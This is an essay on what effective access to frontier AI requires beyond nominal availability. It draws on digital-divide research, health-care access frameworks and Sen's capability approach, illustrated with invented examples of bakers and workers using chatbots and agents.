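# Meaningful access to frontier AI: what it requires beyond being available

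## What access to frontier AI means, and why being offered it is not enough

Access to frontier AI is the opportunity to use the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Frontier AI also includes systems that their developers have not yet released to the public. AI companies and governments have promised to give everyone access to advanced AI. The value of that promise depends on what people can do with a system once they have it, which can differ greatly between two people with the same account.

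Suppose two bakers each have a free account with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Both want a grant to replace an old oven, and the application asks for a budget, an estimate of the energy saved and a two-page case. One baker works at a laptop and writes in English. She has used chatbots enough to know to paste in the grant's criteria and check the chatbot's sums, and she submits a good application the same evening. The other baker has a phone with a small prepaid data allowance, and he writes in a language the model handles less well. He asks for a grant application, gets a page of generalities, can't tell which figures are invented, and gives up after an hour.

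Both bakers have nominal access, meaning that a company offers them the service and permits them to use it, whether or not they can do anything useful with it. Only the first has effective access, which is a real opportunity to use a service of adequate quality to get something done that one has reason to want done. How much someone uses AI doesn't prove whether they have effective access. A baker who could finish the application with AI but prefers to write it herself still has it, and a person can send fifty messages a day without getting anything they value. Adequate quality depends on the task, so a chatbot that is good enough for rewording an email may be useless for preparing a year's accounts.

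### How people reach frontier AI at the end of 2026

The free ChatGPT account has become fairly generous. In August 2026 OpenAI began to allow free users unlimited text chats, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026), and Bonifacic (2026) confirms this in *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free version. At the same time, OpenAI announced an option that gives more reliable answers, for subscribers to its paid Plus and Pro plans. Free users can now chat in text as much as subscribers can, but subscribers can get replies they can trust more. That matters most to someone like the second baker, who can't check a budget for himself.

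Paying does not remove the limits either. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted to a billing mistake in its launch of the GPT-6.2 models. After it corrected the mistake, the same work used more of a subscriber's allowance. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) reported that paying users could hit their limits up to 40% faster. At that rate, an allowance covers about 29% less work.

These allowances exist because every answer costs the provider money. Providers measure and bill AI use in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. To read and write tokens, a model needs inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Software developers typically pay by the token to use models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An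 API gives developers much more freedom than a chat window does, but it is of little use to people who don't write software or employ someone who does.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. OpenAI's page on *GPT-6.2* describes what the model brings to the API, to Codex (the company's coding agent) and to ChatGPT Work, and the company's developer documentation covers agents that search the web, operate a computer and run on a schedule. An agent uses tokens at every step, so one request can use far more inference compute than one reply in a chat. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that keeping costs down is more important because tools like ChatGPT Work take on entire projects instead of simply answering questions.

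Text chat can give the bakers advice about their application, but an agent could complete it by looking up the criteria, building the spreadsheet and filling in the form. A promise of unlimited text chat therefore covers the form of use that generally takes the least computing power from the provider. Agents also require users to notice when they get stuck in unproductive loops or end tasks too early. Keverenge reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of both problems, though OpenAI believes that some reviewers missed last-minute improvements.

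The remaining route is the open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. In principle this route offers users the most, since they get the model itself, but it is often the hardest to use.

### Three levels of digital divide

Gaps like the one between the bakers existed before AI. People who studied the spread of computers and the internet repeatedly found them, and eventually distinguished three levels of what they called the digital divide.

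The first-level divide is about connection, without which even a free chatbot account is useless. *Falling Through the Net* (1995), by NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, surveyed the "have nots" of rural and urban America, who lacked telephones, personal computers and modems. This divide has narrowed but is still very large. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion remain offline. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile signal, but only 76% use the internet, so at least a fifth of humanity has a signal and is still offline.

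The second-level divide is about skill and use among people who are already connected. Hargittai (2001), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, objected that research on the digital divide only sorted people into users and non-users, and she wanted to know what users could do. For Princeton University's Web Use Project, she drew a random sample of households in Mercer County, New Jersey, and reported on 63 people who went online at least once a month for more than email. At a university office, each could choose a PC or a Macintosh and any of the three most popular browsers, all on the same fast connection. They had to find seventeen things, including the main federal tax form, a recipe safe for someone with lactose intolerance, a local used car of a particular make and year, and a site that compared presidential candidates' views on abortion.

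The quickest people finished in twenty minutes and the slowest took more than a hundred. Most people eventually found most of the items, but some failed on up to half. A few barely knew what the browser's Back button was. One typed search terms without spaces, believing that the web did not allow them. Any survey of internet connection would have counted all of these people as having access.

Hargittai's results were preliminary, her sample was small, and an unfamiliar computer may have slowed some people down. But Mercer County was one of the richest counties in the United States, and she left out Trenton, its poorest part, so skill probably varied more in the whole population than in her sample.

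Generative AI seems to have the same kind of divide, though the evidence so far covers training and patterns of use more than measured skill. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian-speaking adults, found that gender, age, education and income shape who takes up chatbots. Half of the chatbot users had received no AI training, and purposeful, productive use was concentrated among people with training and greater skills. In *Beyond Automation*, Lin (2025) argues from the literature, without measuring the gap, that workers who "nominally have access to AI" differ in whether they can build it into their work. In Lin's account, workers with steady computing resources and organisational support experiment and improve, while those with small quotas, unstable access or little training ask occasional questions.

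Differences in use are also harder to interpret than differences in connection. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, classified 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had in 2024 with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot. Earlier studies of the internet had found that better-off users tended towards email and news, and worse-off users towards entertainment. Across countries, Daepp and Slaughter found something closer to the reverse. In poorer countries, a larger share of users tended to use the chatbot mainly for schooling (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per head), while leisure use rose with income (0.69). The sample covers only people who came back to the chatbot repeatedly, and in a country where few people are online those may mostly be students. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that people in richer countries always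 put a technology to more serious use.

The third-level divide concerns who ends up better off from using the internet. In *The third-level digital divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) asked a representative sample of the Dutch population what they had gained from being online. People of higher social status gained more in several important domains, and their advantage lay in what they achieved online rather than how extensively they used the internet. In a London School of Economics press release about the study (LSE, 2016), Helsper said, "Not everyone is able to translate internet use into tangible everyday benefits." Disabled, retired and unemployed people and carers benefited least.

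This finding is the biggest problem for measuring access by counting users, or even hours of use, because equal use went with unequal benefit. Effective access, as defined above, falls between the second level and the third. It requires more than skill, because a skilled user may still have a service too weak for the job. But it does not guarantee a result, so the first baker has effective access even if someone else gets the grant.

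### Releasing a system and making it accessible

Research on the digital divide mostly starts from users and their circumstances. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from what an AI system requires of its users. It distinguishes release from access. Release is the developer's decision about which components to make available, such as the weights, code or training data, and to whom. Access covers the practical needs a person must meet to use those components. The paper argues that policy debate has focused on release, especially whether models should be open or closed, even though access does more to determine the consequences.

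They divide access along three axes. Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run a system, whether the user buys the machines, rents them or pays by the token. Technical usability covers what a person needs to operate the system: a chat window, an API, clear documentation and technical skill. It also includes whether the provider admits users of their age or from their country. Utility is how well the system's features suit the user's needs, such as whether it works well in their language and can take in images or a document as long as the one they have. Both bakers use the service for free, so the second baker's trouble lies in usability and utility, not price.

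Solaiman and colleagues applied these axes to four leading models of early 2025, two of them open-weight (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3) and two closed (OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Openness was a poor guide to how they compared on these axes. Users could fine-tune all four (adapt them with further training). Only the two closed models accepted images. The documentation for the two open models listed eight languages for Llama and dozens for DeepSeek.

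An open-weight model can be less accessible than a closed one. Running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises required at least $200,000 worth of processors at the prices of the time, plus electricity and the work of installing, configuring and maintaining the model, while using the closed models required only a browser. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk about the paper, Solaiman (2025) asked her audience how many had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one, even though they were interested enough in AI to attend a talk on release policy.

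An open-weight model can be about as easy to use as a closed one if a company hosts it and puts a chat window in front of it. Smaller open-weight models can also run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, though they are usually less capable. People who run their own copy get things that a hosted service can't guarantee: their data stays with them, nobody meters their use, and the model doesn't change unless they change it. Whether openness improves access therefore depends on the user. A well-funded laboratory may gain a great deal from downloadable weights, while the bakers gain almost nothing unless somebody else uses the weights to build a service.

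Solaiman and colleagues built their framework to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, since making a system easier to use helps criminals as well as legitimate users. They deliberately treat a model's performance and its ability to act as an agent as considerations alongside access, rather than part of it. That is reasonable for comparing release decisions but inadequate for judging effective access, which requires a service good enough for the task. By late 2026, the largest difference between two users' access may be whether they have a model that answers questions or an agent that carries out the project.

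They also set aside the concentration of power, which really is a separate issue. Power is concentrated when a few actors can decide outcomes for many others without effective checks. Even if both bakers had everything they needed to finish their applications, they would still depend on a company that can change the model, the price or the allowance, as OpenAI's subscribers found in November when the same plan began to buy less work. The company might also keep a stronger system for itself, or sell a rival bakery chain a thousand times as much computation.

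So there are two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is what a person needs, beyond being offered a service, to have effective access to frontier AI. The second is whether power would spread if everyone had that access, or stay with those who own the systems and can afford to use them most.

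## How health researchers define access

For more than fifty years, health researchers have studied what people need besides a nearby service. They did this because governments kept adding hospitals and doctors, but many people in need still went without care.

After the Second World War, the United States tried to improve access by adding hospital beds, and in the 1960s by adding health workers. The Institute of Medicine's *Access to Health Care in America* (1993) describes how this led people to measure access by counting beds, facilities and providers relative to population. By the early 1990s the country had many more doctors and some 600 community health centres. But many poor patients struggled to find a doctor who would accept Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, largely because it paid doctors so little. Many people in areas with plenty of doctors couldn't get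 the care they needed, while others got care in areas with an official shortage.

The Health Systems Development Programme found a similar bias in poorer countries. Policymakers concentrated on adding facilities to reduce travel distances, and paid less attention to barriers on the patient's side, such as the burden of fees.

Counting chatbot accounts has the same weakness as counting beds. Either number can rise while the people who most need help get none.

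### Access as fit

Health researchers still widely use a definition from Penchansky and Thomas (1981), who called access "a concept representing the degree of 'fit' between the clients and the system" (quoted in BITRE's *What is Access?*). On this view, whether a clinic is accessible depends on the people who need it as well as on the clinic itself. The same clinic may suit a retired driver who lives nearby and be useless to a shift worker without a car.

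They divided fit into five dimensions. Availability is how the number and type of services compare with what clients need. For example, one dentist may be too few for a large town. Accessibility, in their narrow sense, is where the service is and whether clients can travel there. Accommodation is how the service receives people, such as whether they can walk in or telephone. Affordability is how the cost compares with what clients can pay, and acceptability is how clients perceive the service.

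Later researchers have changed the list. McIntyre, Thiede and Birch (2009), in *Access as a policy-relevant concept in low- and middle-income countries*, use only availability, affordability and acceptability. Saurman (2016), in *Improving access*, keeps all five and adds awareness, because a service can't help people who don't know about it. The number of items matters less than the idea of fit, which also works outside medicine. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau for infrastructure and transport, adapted it to services in general.

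Even researchers who use all five dimensions tend to find evidence on only a few. A 2025 systematic review, *The impact of policy levers on mental health service utilization and access*, looked for all five in studies of care for autistic children. Four studies assessed affordability, three assessed availability, and none assessed accessibility, accommodation or acceptability.

### Potential and realised access

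Ronald Andersen, an American health services researcher, started in the 1960s from a different question: why do some people use health care and others not? *A Framework for Evaluating Safety-Net and Other Community-Level Factors on Access*, by Davidson, Andersen and colleagues, summarises the three kinds of cause in his model. Predisposing factors, such as education, language and beliefs about health, make people more or less inclined to use care. Enabling factors, such as income, insurance and having a regular doctor, make it easier or harder to use. Need means a condition that the person or a health professional recognises as requiring treatment. In earlier studies, individual characteristics explained only about 20% to 25% of the variation in access, so the paper proposes adding features of the community, such as local clinics and public funding.

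Andersen also distinguished potential access from realised access. As *Identifying the factors promoting colorectal cancer screening uptake in Hong Kong* explains, potential access is the presence of enabling resources, such as insurance, and realised access is the actual use of services. Researchers disagree about which should be the goal. *Non-degree allopathic practitioners as first contact points for acute illness episodes*, a study of rural northern India, reports that some argue access has little value if nobody uses it, while others reply that potential access can be valuable in itself, even to people who never use it. Someone with a good hospital nearby does seem better off, even in a year when she stays healthy.

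Realised access is easier to measure, but it can be misleading. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a poor mother who takes her asthmatic child to a clinic but can't afford the medicine the doctor prescribes. The clinic records a visit even though the child goes untreated. In *The Behavioral Model for Vulnerable Populations*, Gelberg, Andersen and Leake (2000) found a similar gap between using services and getting better. They interviewed and examined 363 homeless adults and followed those with health problems for up to eight months. Of those with high blood pressure, 81% got care, compared with 33% of those with impaired vision, but using the available services generally made no difference to health outcomes. People did better if they had a regular clinic or doctor.

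Both of Andersen's terms differ slightly from effective access. Potential access means having the resources to use a service, but a person may have insurance, or a chatbot account, without being able to benefit from it. Realised access means actual use, so it leaves out people who could use a service well but choose not to. McIntyre and colleagues come closer by defining access as a person's empowerment to use care and recommending that it be evaluated directly instead of inferred from use.

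### Five steps to care, and the ability each one takes

*Patient-centred access to health care* (Levesque, Harris and Russell, 2013) draws on earlier definitions to define access as the opportunity to identify a need for care, seek a service, reach it, obtain or use it, and have the need met. Each step depends on both a feature of the service and a corresponding ability of the patient.

A service is approachable if people can find out that it exists, that they can reach it and that it could help them. The matching ability is perceiving a need for care, which depends on what people know and believe about health and illness. A man who thinks chest pain is a normal part of ageing won't look for a cardiologist, however well the hospital advertises.

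Acceptability concerns social and cultural obstacles to care. Levesque and colleagues give the example of a society that forbids casual physical contact between unmarried men and women, where a mostly male staff would make care less acceptable to women. Patients must also be able to seek care, which requires autonomy, knowledge of the options and rights they can rely on. Members of an ethnic minority who expect abuse or neglect may never seek care.

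This framework combines availability and accommodation into a single dimension, which also includes what Penchansky and Thomas called accessibility. The service must have enough capacity, and people must be able to get to it in time. People's ability to reach it depends on mobility, transport and free time. A casual worker who can't leave work during the day may be unable to see a doctor two streets away.

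Affordability includes travel costs and lost earnings as well as the price of care. Levesque and colleagues consider patients able to pay only if they can find the money without selling their home or giving up other basic necessities.

Finally, appropriateness is the fit between the service and the patient's need. It covers whether care comes in time, how carefully staff assess the problem, and how good the treatment is. The ability to engage is the patient's ability to take part in decisions and see the treatment through. A diabetic with excellent doctors still has to manage his own diet and insulin.

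The same five pairs apply to AI. The failures in the table are invented examples.

| Feature of the service | Ability of the person | What the pair requires for AI | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approachability | To perceive | People know that a suitable system exists and recognise tasks it could help with | A tenant gets an eviction notice she can't follow. She thinks chatbots are for homework, so it never occurs to her to ask one. |
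| Acceptability | To seek | People trust the service enough to use it and feel free to do so | An asylum seeker wants help with his statement but won't type his story into a system whose owner might pass it on. |
| Availability and accommodation | To reach | The service works where, when and on what device people need it | A carer's only free hour is on the bus. The agent that could do her paperwork runs only on a desktop computer. |
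| Affordability | To pay | People can buy enough use for the task without giving up necessities | A translator's allowance runs out halfway through a job, and the next plan up costs a week's income. |
| Appropriateness | To engage | The system is good enough for the task, and people can direct and check it | A shopkeeper's cash-flow forecast leaves out sales tax. He doesn't know to look for the mistake, and he borrows too little. |

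The table has no separate row for permission. A company that bars users from some countries, or reserves its strongest model for selected customers, makes the model unavailable to the people it excludes by choice, not because it lacks capacity. Health services also have rules about who may use them, but such rules matter more for frontier AI because the public may not be able to use the most capable systems at all.

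The steps also show why making something free can achieve less than people expect. Levesque and colleagues draw on Julio Frenk, a Mexican public health researcher who described obstacles as coming in sequence. Patients who overcome distance and price may then be hindered by how the service is organised. The baker with the prepaid phone similarly got past the first four pairs but failed at the last, because the model was weak in his language and he couldn't check its figures. Making a paid plan free would at most give him a better model, and he would still have to judge its work.

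Most attempts to improve access focus on the service. Richard, Furler and colleagues (2016), in *Equity of access to primary healthcare for vulnerable populations*, asked researchers, doctors, nurses and others to describe innovations that helped vulnerable people get primary care. They classified 240 innovations using the framework of Levesque and colleagues, two of whom (Levesque and Russell) also co-wrote the survey. About 73% addressed only features of the service, under 1% addressed only people's abilities, and 26% addressed both. The sample came mostly from Canada and Australia, and short descriptions may have left things out, but the imbalance is large. One innovation that addressed both was a free weekly breakfast for homeless people in Byron Bay, Australia. Health workers treated people there, so nobody had to recognise a problem and book an appointment first. An equivalent for AI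 might be a librarian who helps people with their forms and shows them which parts a chatbot can handle.

### Does a poor service count as access?

Levesque and colleagues argue that people who can use only poor-quality services have restricted access. If a poor person can see only an untrained healer and their health suffers, while a wealthier person can see a specialist and their health improves, it would be odd to say that both have access to health care. People want access because it gives them a chance of effective care.

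Others would keep quality out of the definition. Frenk, whom Levesque and colleagues cite for this view, reserved the word "access" for people's ability to seek and obtain care. A good reason to separate access from quality is that problems with each can need different remedies. India's Janani Suraksha Yojana programme paid women to give birth in health facilities. It increased facility births among more than 50 million women but did not improve the survival of mothers or newborns. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) explains that many of the births took place in primary care centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications.

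Kruk and colleagues estimated how many deaths result from poor care and how many from not using care. For 61 conditions, they compared death rates among the sick in 137 low- and middle-income countries with those in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. After setting aside deaths that public health measures could have prevented, they attributed 8.6 million deaths in 2016 to failures of health care. Of these 8.6 million people, 5.0 million had received poor care and 3.6 million had not used care.

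The split depends on some strong assumptions. The researchers couldn't observe death rates among people who never sought care, so they estimated them from countries in the same region with high death rates. They also treated keeping patients in care as the health system's responsibility, whereas Levesque and colleagues might attribute some dropouts to patients' ability to engage. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a policy that only brought more people into care would leave much of the problem unsolved.

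Whether a free AI plan with a weaker model provides access depends on the definition. On the narrow definition, anyone who can find and use the plan has access to AI, and the model's weakness is a separate issue. A company could truthfully announce universal access while keeping every reliable model for subscribers. On the broad definition, access depends on the task. If the free model explains a parking fine as well as the paid one does, free users lose nothing. If only the paid model can prepare a sound budget, people who can't pay have restricted access to help with budgets, even with unlimited messages.

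The broad definition is better for judging a promise of access, since people value AI for what they can get done with it. But it could become too strict, because anyone without the best model could be said to have restricted access wherever that model does better than the free one. The Institute of Medicine faced this problem when it defined access by "the best possible health outcomes", which it admitted was an ideal. In 1983, a US presidential commission had called for the more modest "adequate level of care without excessive burdens". Effective access similarly requires only that the service be good enough for the task, even if a better one exists. Recording quality separately from reach, as Kruk and colleagues did, is still useful because someone with a bad model and someone with no connection need different help.

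### Where the comparison with health care breaks down

Doctors can often tell that a person needs treatment, even if the person feels fine, which gives health researchers a fairly firm place to start. The Institute of Medicine recommended tracking services that clearly improve outcomes, such as Pap smears, which detect cervical cancer early. It advised against judging access by deaths from pancreatic cancer, for which no reliable screening test existed. With a list of treatable conditions, researchers can look for people who have one and go without care. They can also count how many people drop out on the way to effective treatment, as in Tanahashi's stages of coverage.

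No such list exists for AI, and it would be hard to write one because the uses of AI are so varied and new ones appear with each generation of models. One could instead start with tasks people clearly need to do, such as claiming a benefit or answering a court summons, and ask whether they could get adequate help from AI. Even then, people need the result and may not need AI to get it, for example if a tenant already has a good lawyer. Insulin is different, because a diabetic who needs it can't use good advice instead.

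Non-use is weaker evidence of an access problem for AI than for health care, because people can reasonably avoid AI if they enjoy doing the work themselves, want to keep a skill or distrust the company. The Institute of Medicine sees good reason to suspect an access problem when a group systematically underuses care that would improve its health. Andersen's model likewise classes access as inequitable when beliefs about health determine who gets care. Applied to AI, that rule would treat a novelist's refusal to use a chatbot on her drafts as a case of inequitable access.

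A refusal to use AI may not be an informed choice. Gelberg and colleagues concluded that homeless people were willing to get care if they believed it was important, and someone who has only seen AI write bad jokes may know little about what she is turning down. A survey of non-users should therefore ask whether they want to use AI, whether they could if they wanted to, and what they think it could do for them.

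The comparison is weakest where people compete. One patient's treatment seldom leaves another worse off, and a vaccination may protect the neighbours. Davidson and colleagues do describe low-income patients competing for limited services in areas where many people depend on them, but one patient's recovery doesn't make anyone else ill.

One person's successful use of AI can harm another. If two bakers apply for a single grant, a better application from one lowers the other's chances. The second baker's chatbot may be as good as it was last year but no longer adequate, because other applicants now have agents that research the funder and redraft the case twenty times. Contests between users with unequal AI also affect who holds power, but even apart from that, they complicate the idea of a service that is good enough. A hip replacement works equally well whatever treatment the neighbours get,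 but a guaranteed minimum of AI help might have to rise with whatever competitors can use.

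## What capability theory adds: from resources to real options

We can judge access to AI by what a person could do with it if they chose to, even without anything like medicine's list of treatable diseases. This is the idea behind the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed in answer to a question about equality.

### Why equal goods can leave people unequal

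People who believe in equality have to decide what should be equal. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen tested three answers against the case of a disabled man.

Utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would give each extra pound to whoever gets the most happiness from it. If the man gets less happiness from money than others do, he would end up with a lower income as well as a disability. Some egalitarians would instead make everyone equally happy. That helps the man if he is miserable but not if he is cheerful, although he has trouble moving about either way. The American philosopher John Rawls compared people by their "primary goods", things he presumed every rational person wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls's theory gives nothing extra for the disability, because the man already has the same goods as others.

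Sen argued that all three leave out whether the man can do basic things such as move about, feed himself properly and take part in the life of his community. He called these abilities basic capabilities. He accused Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" for valuing goods rather than what they do for people. The distinction wouldn't matter much if people were alike, but their needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so equal goods can leave them with very unequal abilities.

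Whole countries differ in the same way. In *The Concept of Development* (1988), Sen pointed out that South Africa's national product per head in 1984 was over seven times China's, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 69 in China. He linked the gap closely to South Africa's unequal distribution of income, so the comparison doesn't clearly show people getting different results from the same resources. His example of metabolism shows this more clearly, since two people can eat the same food and one will end up better nourished.

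### From a bicycle to a capability set

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), Sen explained the idea with a bicycle. The bicycle is a good, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. That gives its owner the capability to move about, which may give her pleasure. Sen thought the capability comes closest to what people mean by a standard of living. Owning the bicycle isn't enough, because the owner may be unable to ride it. Pleasure is a poor guide too, since a cheerful person who can't get around may be happier than a bad-tempered cyclist.

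Sen's short book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) puts this sequence into notation. Call a person's goods x and the characteristics of those goods c(x). She uses them in some way, f. The result, f(c(x)), is a combination of "functionings", Sen's word for the things a person does and is, such as cycling to work or being well fed. As the economist Ortrud Leßmann explains, what a person can achieve depends on two sets: X, all the bundles of goods she can get, and F, all the ways of using them that she can manage. Her capability set, Q, contains every combination of functionings she could reach by pairing a bundle from X with a use from F:

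Q = { f(c(x)) : x in X and f in F }

A good's characteristics are the same for everyone, but F varies from person to person, so two people with identical goods can have very different capability sets.

Suppose Priya and Daniel pay for the same AI plan and use it on the same kind of laptop. The AI can explain official letters, draft replies, teach a subject and build spreadsheets. Both want to appeal against a mistaken tax bill, pass a bookkeeping course and change a shift rota that leaves them without childcare on Thursdays.

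Priya has six free hours a week and runs her own team. Daniel has three, and he packs boxes in a warehouse where the manager sets the rota and won't discuss it. With the AI's help, the course takes either of them two hours a week, and working out a better rota takes one. The appeal takes Priya one hour a week but Daniel two, because he reads slowly.

Priya can do all three things. Daniel can do the appeal or the course, but not both, because together they would take four hours and he only has three. He can't change the rota, because his manager can ignore even a perfect one produced by the AI.

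If a survey asked Daniel about each task separately, he could truthfully say that he can appeal and that he can take the course. Sen's set contains combinations so that it also captures the choice Daniel has to make between them. If Priya decided to take only the course, she and Daniel might end up doing the same thing, but she would have turned down options he never had. Sen thought this freedom to choose is itself part of how well a person's life is going.

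Daniel could do both the appeal and the course if the service read his letters aloud well enough to cut his work on the appeal to an hour a week. Doubling his AI allowance would not help him. To change the rota, he needs a union or a different manager.

### Conversion factors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines conversion factors as the personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn means into a functioning. Daniel's slow reading is a personal factor. His lack of authority at work is a sociopolitical one, as are rules and customs about who may do what. Environmental factors include the electricity supply, the mobile signal and whether he has a quiet place to work. His free time falls into more than one group, since it depends on his employer, his family and how quickly he gets things done.

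The health framework in the previous section matched features of a service with abilities of its users. Daniel's trouble with the rota comes from neither, because the AI works and he knows how to use it. Conversion factors also include the other people and institutions that decide what a person can do with a result.

Conversion factors also affect one another. Someone who can't walk is far more mobile in a city with wheelchairs and ramps than in one without them. Slow reading is a serious obstacle to using a text-only service but a minor one if the service can talk. Providers can therefore change how much personal factors limit people.

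Researchers had applied these ideas to information technology before chatbots became common. In *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design* (2013), Oosterlaken discusses public internet centres, which became popular in development projects in the hope that farmers would look up better methods. But a farmer might not read well enough to use the internet, or the advice might not suit local farming practices.

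Oosterlaken and two co-authors also studied MP3 players that the charity Practical Action introduced in Zimbabwe's Mbire district. People there named the device "kamuchina kemombe", a machine with knowledge of cattle management. They didn't need to be able to read to listen to it. In Oosterlaken's view, the details of a device's design and the people and institutions around it all matter.

Dorothea Kleine, a geographer, applied the approach to public internet centres in Chile in *Technologies of Choice?* (2013). Her framework distinguishes between having a choice, being aware of it, using it, and achieving what one wanted. A tenant who thinks chatbots are only for homework has a choice she doesn't know about. Daniel knows he could ask an AI for a better rota, and he could get one, but he still wouldn't achieve what he wanted.

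This earlier work also raises the problem of who decides what a technology is for. Oosterlaken cites research by Ratan and Bailur on internet centres, where people's well-being can conflict with the goals they choose for themselves. A centre's funders might want farmers to check crop prices when the farmers would rather call their relatives. If access means having real options, it includes being able to make those calls as well as check prices.

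### Thresholds and low expectations

Sen deliberately left his theory incomplete. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, this drew criticism and led the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to develop her own version. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. In her view, a just society brings everyone up to a threshold level of each. She also argues for "combined capabilities", which join a person's own abilities with the outside conditions needed to exercise them. Even if Daniel became very good at using AI, he would still lack the combined capability to change his rota.

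The capability approach doesn't have to use thresholds. As Kelleher explains in *Capabilities versus Resources* (2013), a theory of justice needs both a metric for what to compare and a rule for how to distribute it. Someone who accepts capabilities as the metric could want them to be equal, or could want to help the worst-off first. A threshold fits the idea of a service that is good enough for the task, but it allows any amount of inequality among people above the threshold.

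Nussbaum's threshold can apply to what people need to be able to do with or without AI, such as contesting an official decision. AI therefore doesn't need its own place on her list of central capabilities.

People may need better technology over time to reach the same threshold. Sen took an example from Adam Smith, who observed that the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a day-labourer in Smith's Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The capability was still to appear in public without shame, but achieving it took more goods. Similarly, a family without a car may be worse off in a country where most people drive, because public transport is likely to be poor there.

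AI could have the same effect. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) warns that people without AI agents could be at a disadvantage if governments start designing public services around agents. Claiming a benefit might then require an agent, where a paper form was once enough. A government that promised everyone the ability to claim would have to keep the paper form or improve the AI it guaranteed.

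Even a guarantee that keeps improving can't let both bakers win the same grant. Sen's example of an uncrowded beach is similar, because a person can enjoy it only while most others don't know about it. An AI can help one tenant by finding them a cheap flat, but if it tells every tenant about the same flat, most of them gain nothing.

Asking people whether they are satisfied with their AI can mislead, because people adjust what they want to what they think they can get. Philosophers call this adaptive preference. Sen's cheerful disabled man, for example, may be content partly because he expects so little. Similarly, someone whose language chatbots have always handled badly may be delighted by one readable paragraph, while a subscriber used to agents that finish whole projects may complain when one stops halfway. A satisfaction survey could rank the first person's service above the second's.

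What people say about their satisfaction is still part of the evidence. Sen allowed that pleasures and desires count alongside objective facts such as hunger. Clark, in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, surveyed ordinary South Africans about what makes a good life and found that goods, functionings and happiness are less distinct than Sen implies. But people can only judge a service against alternatives they know about. One remedy is to let them try a better service and then ask them again.

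### AI as a primary good

A follower of Rawls could reply that society should make sure everyone has AI and let people decide what to do with it. Sharp and colleagues describe such a proposal, which they call universal basic agency. It treats access to AI agents as a primary good, an all-purpose means that justice entitles every citizen to have. The argument is that an agent that can plan, search and fill in forms will probably help people pursue whatever they consider a good life.

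Universal basic agency requires agents good enough to be of real use across the population, not just accounts for everyone, though some people may have better agents or more of them. Sharp and colleagues distinguish structural availability, whether the law, the market and the infrastructure allow someone to have an agent, from accessibility, whether they can use it given its price, its language and their own skills. They call the idea promising but leave open how good a basic agent must be and whether governments should run one or subsidise private ones.

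The proposal comes close to a capability theory once it includes whether people can use an agent. Under a pure primary-goods view, Priya and Daniel would be equal because they have the same plan. Sharp and colleagues don't hold that view, since they accept that equal formal access can bring very different benefits to people with different skills and knowledge.

Whether agents are all-purpose is also debatable. Money can buy bread, train tickets or whatever else a person wants. An agent is much less flexible, and a novelist who wants to write every word herself may have little use for one. An agent also needs a provider. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few other sources of help to depend on agents most, so those people would suffer most if the service failed. But money can't get someone an agent that no company will sell them, which is a good reason to consider AI separately from income.

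*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) defends an entitlement to AI on different grounds. Developers train models largely on knowledge that the public produced, so the paper argues that companies shouldn't reserve the results for people who can pay. It compares AI to public libraries, and also proposes limiting AI's growth so that energy remains for future generations. This argument gives people a claim to a share in AI regardless of what they do with it, but offers less guidance on how good that share must be. People could be entitled to AI that they can't use, just as a library card entitles them to borrow a tax manual even if they can't read it.

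### Can a government administer a capability standard?

Suppose a government gave every adult the same number of agent hours each year. It could write the rule in one sentence, and anyone could check whether they had received their hours. But to make Priya's and Daniel's capabilities equal, the government would apparently have to find out how fast Daniel reads, how much free time he has and what his manager is like.

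The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002) that a theory of justice must supply a public criterion for judging institutions, and that neither Sen nor Nussbaum has shown that capabilities can provide a workable one. He thinks capability theorists exaggerate how much they differ from resourcists like him, who compare people by the resources they have. Resourcists, too, can object to crime or pollution that stops people using their goods. The remaining dispute is whether justice should take account of the different rates at which people's bodies and minds convert resources into functionings.

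If it should, someone has to decide how much extra each person gets. Pogge wants rules that are fair both among people with different needs and among those who pay, and he thinks capability theorists have yet to specify them. He also worries about labelling some people as naturally inferior. Daniel might well feel insulted by a letter granting him extra AI hours because he reads poorly.

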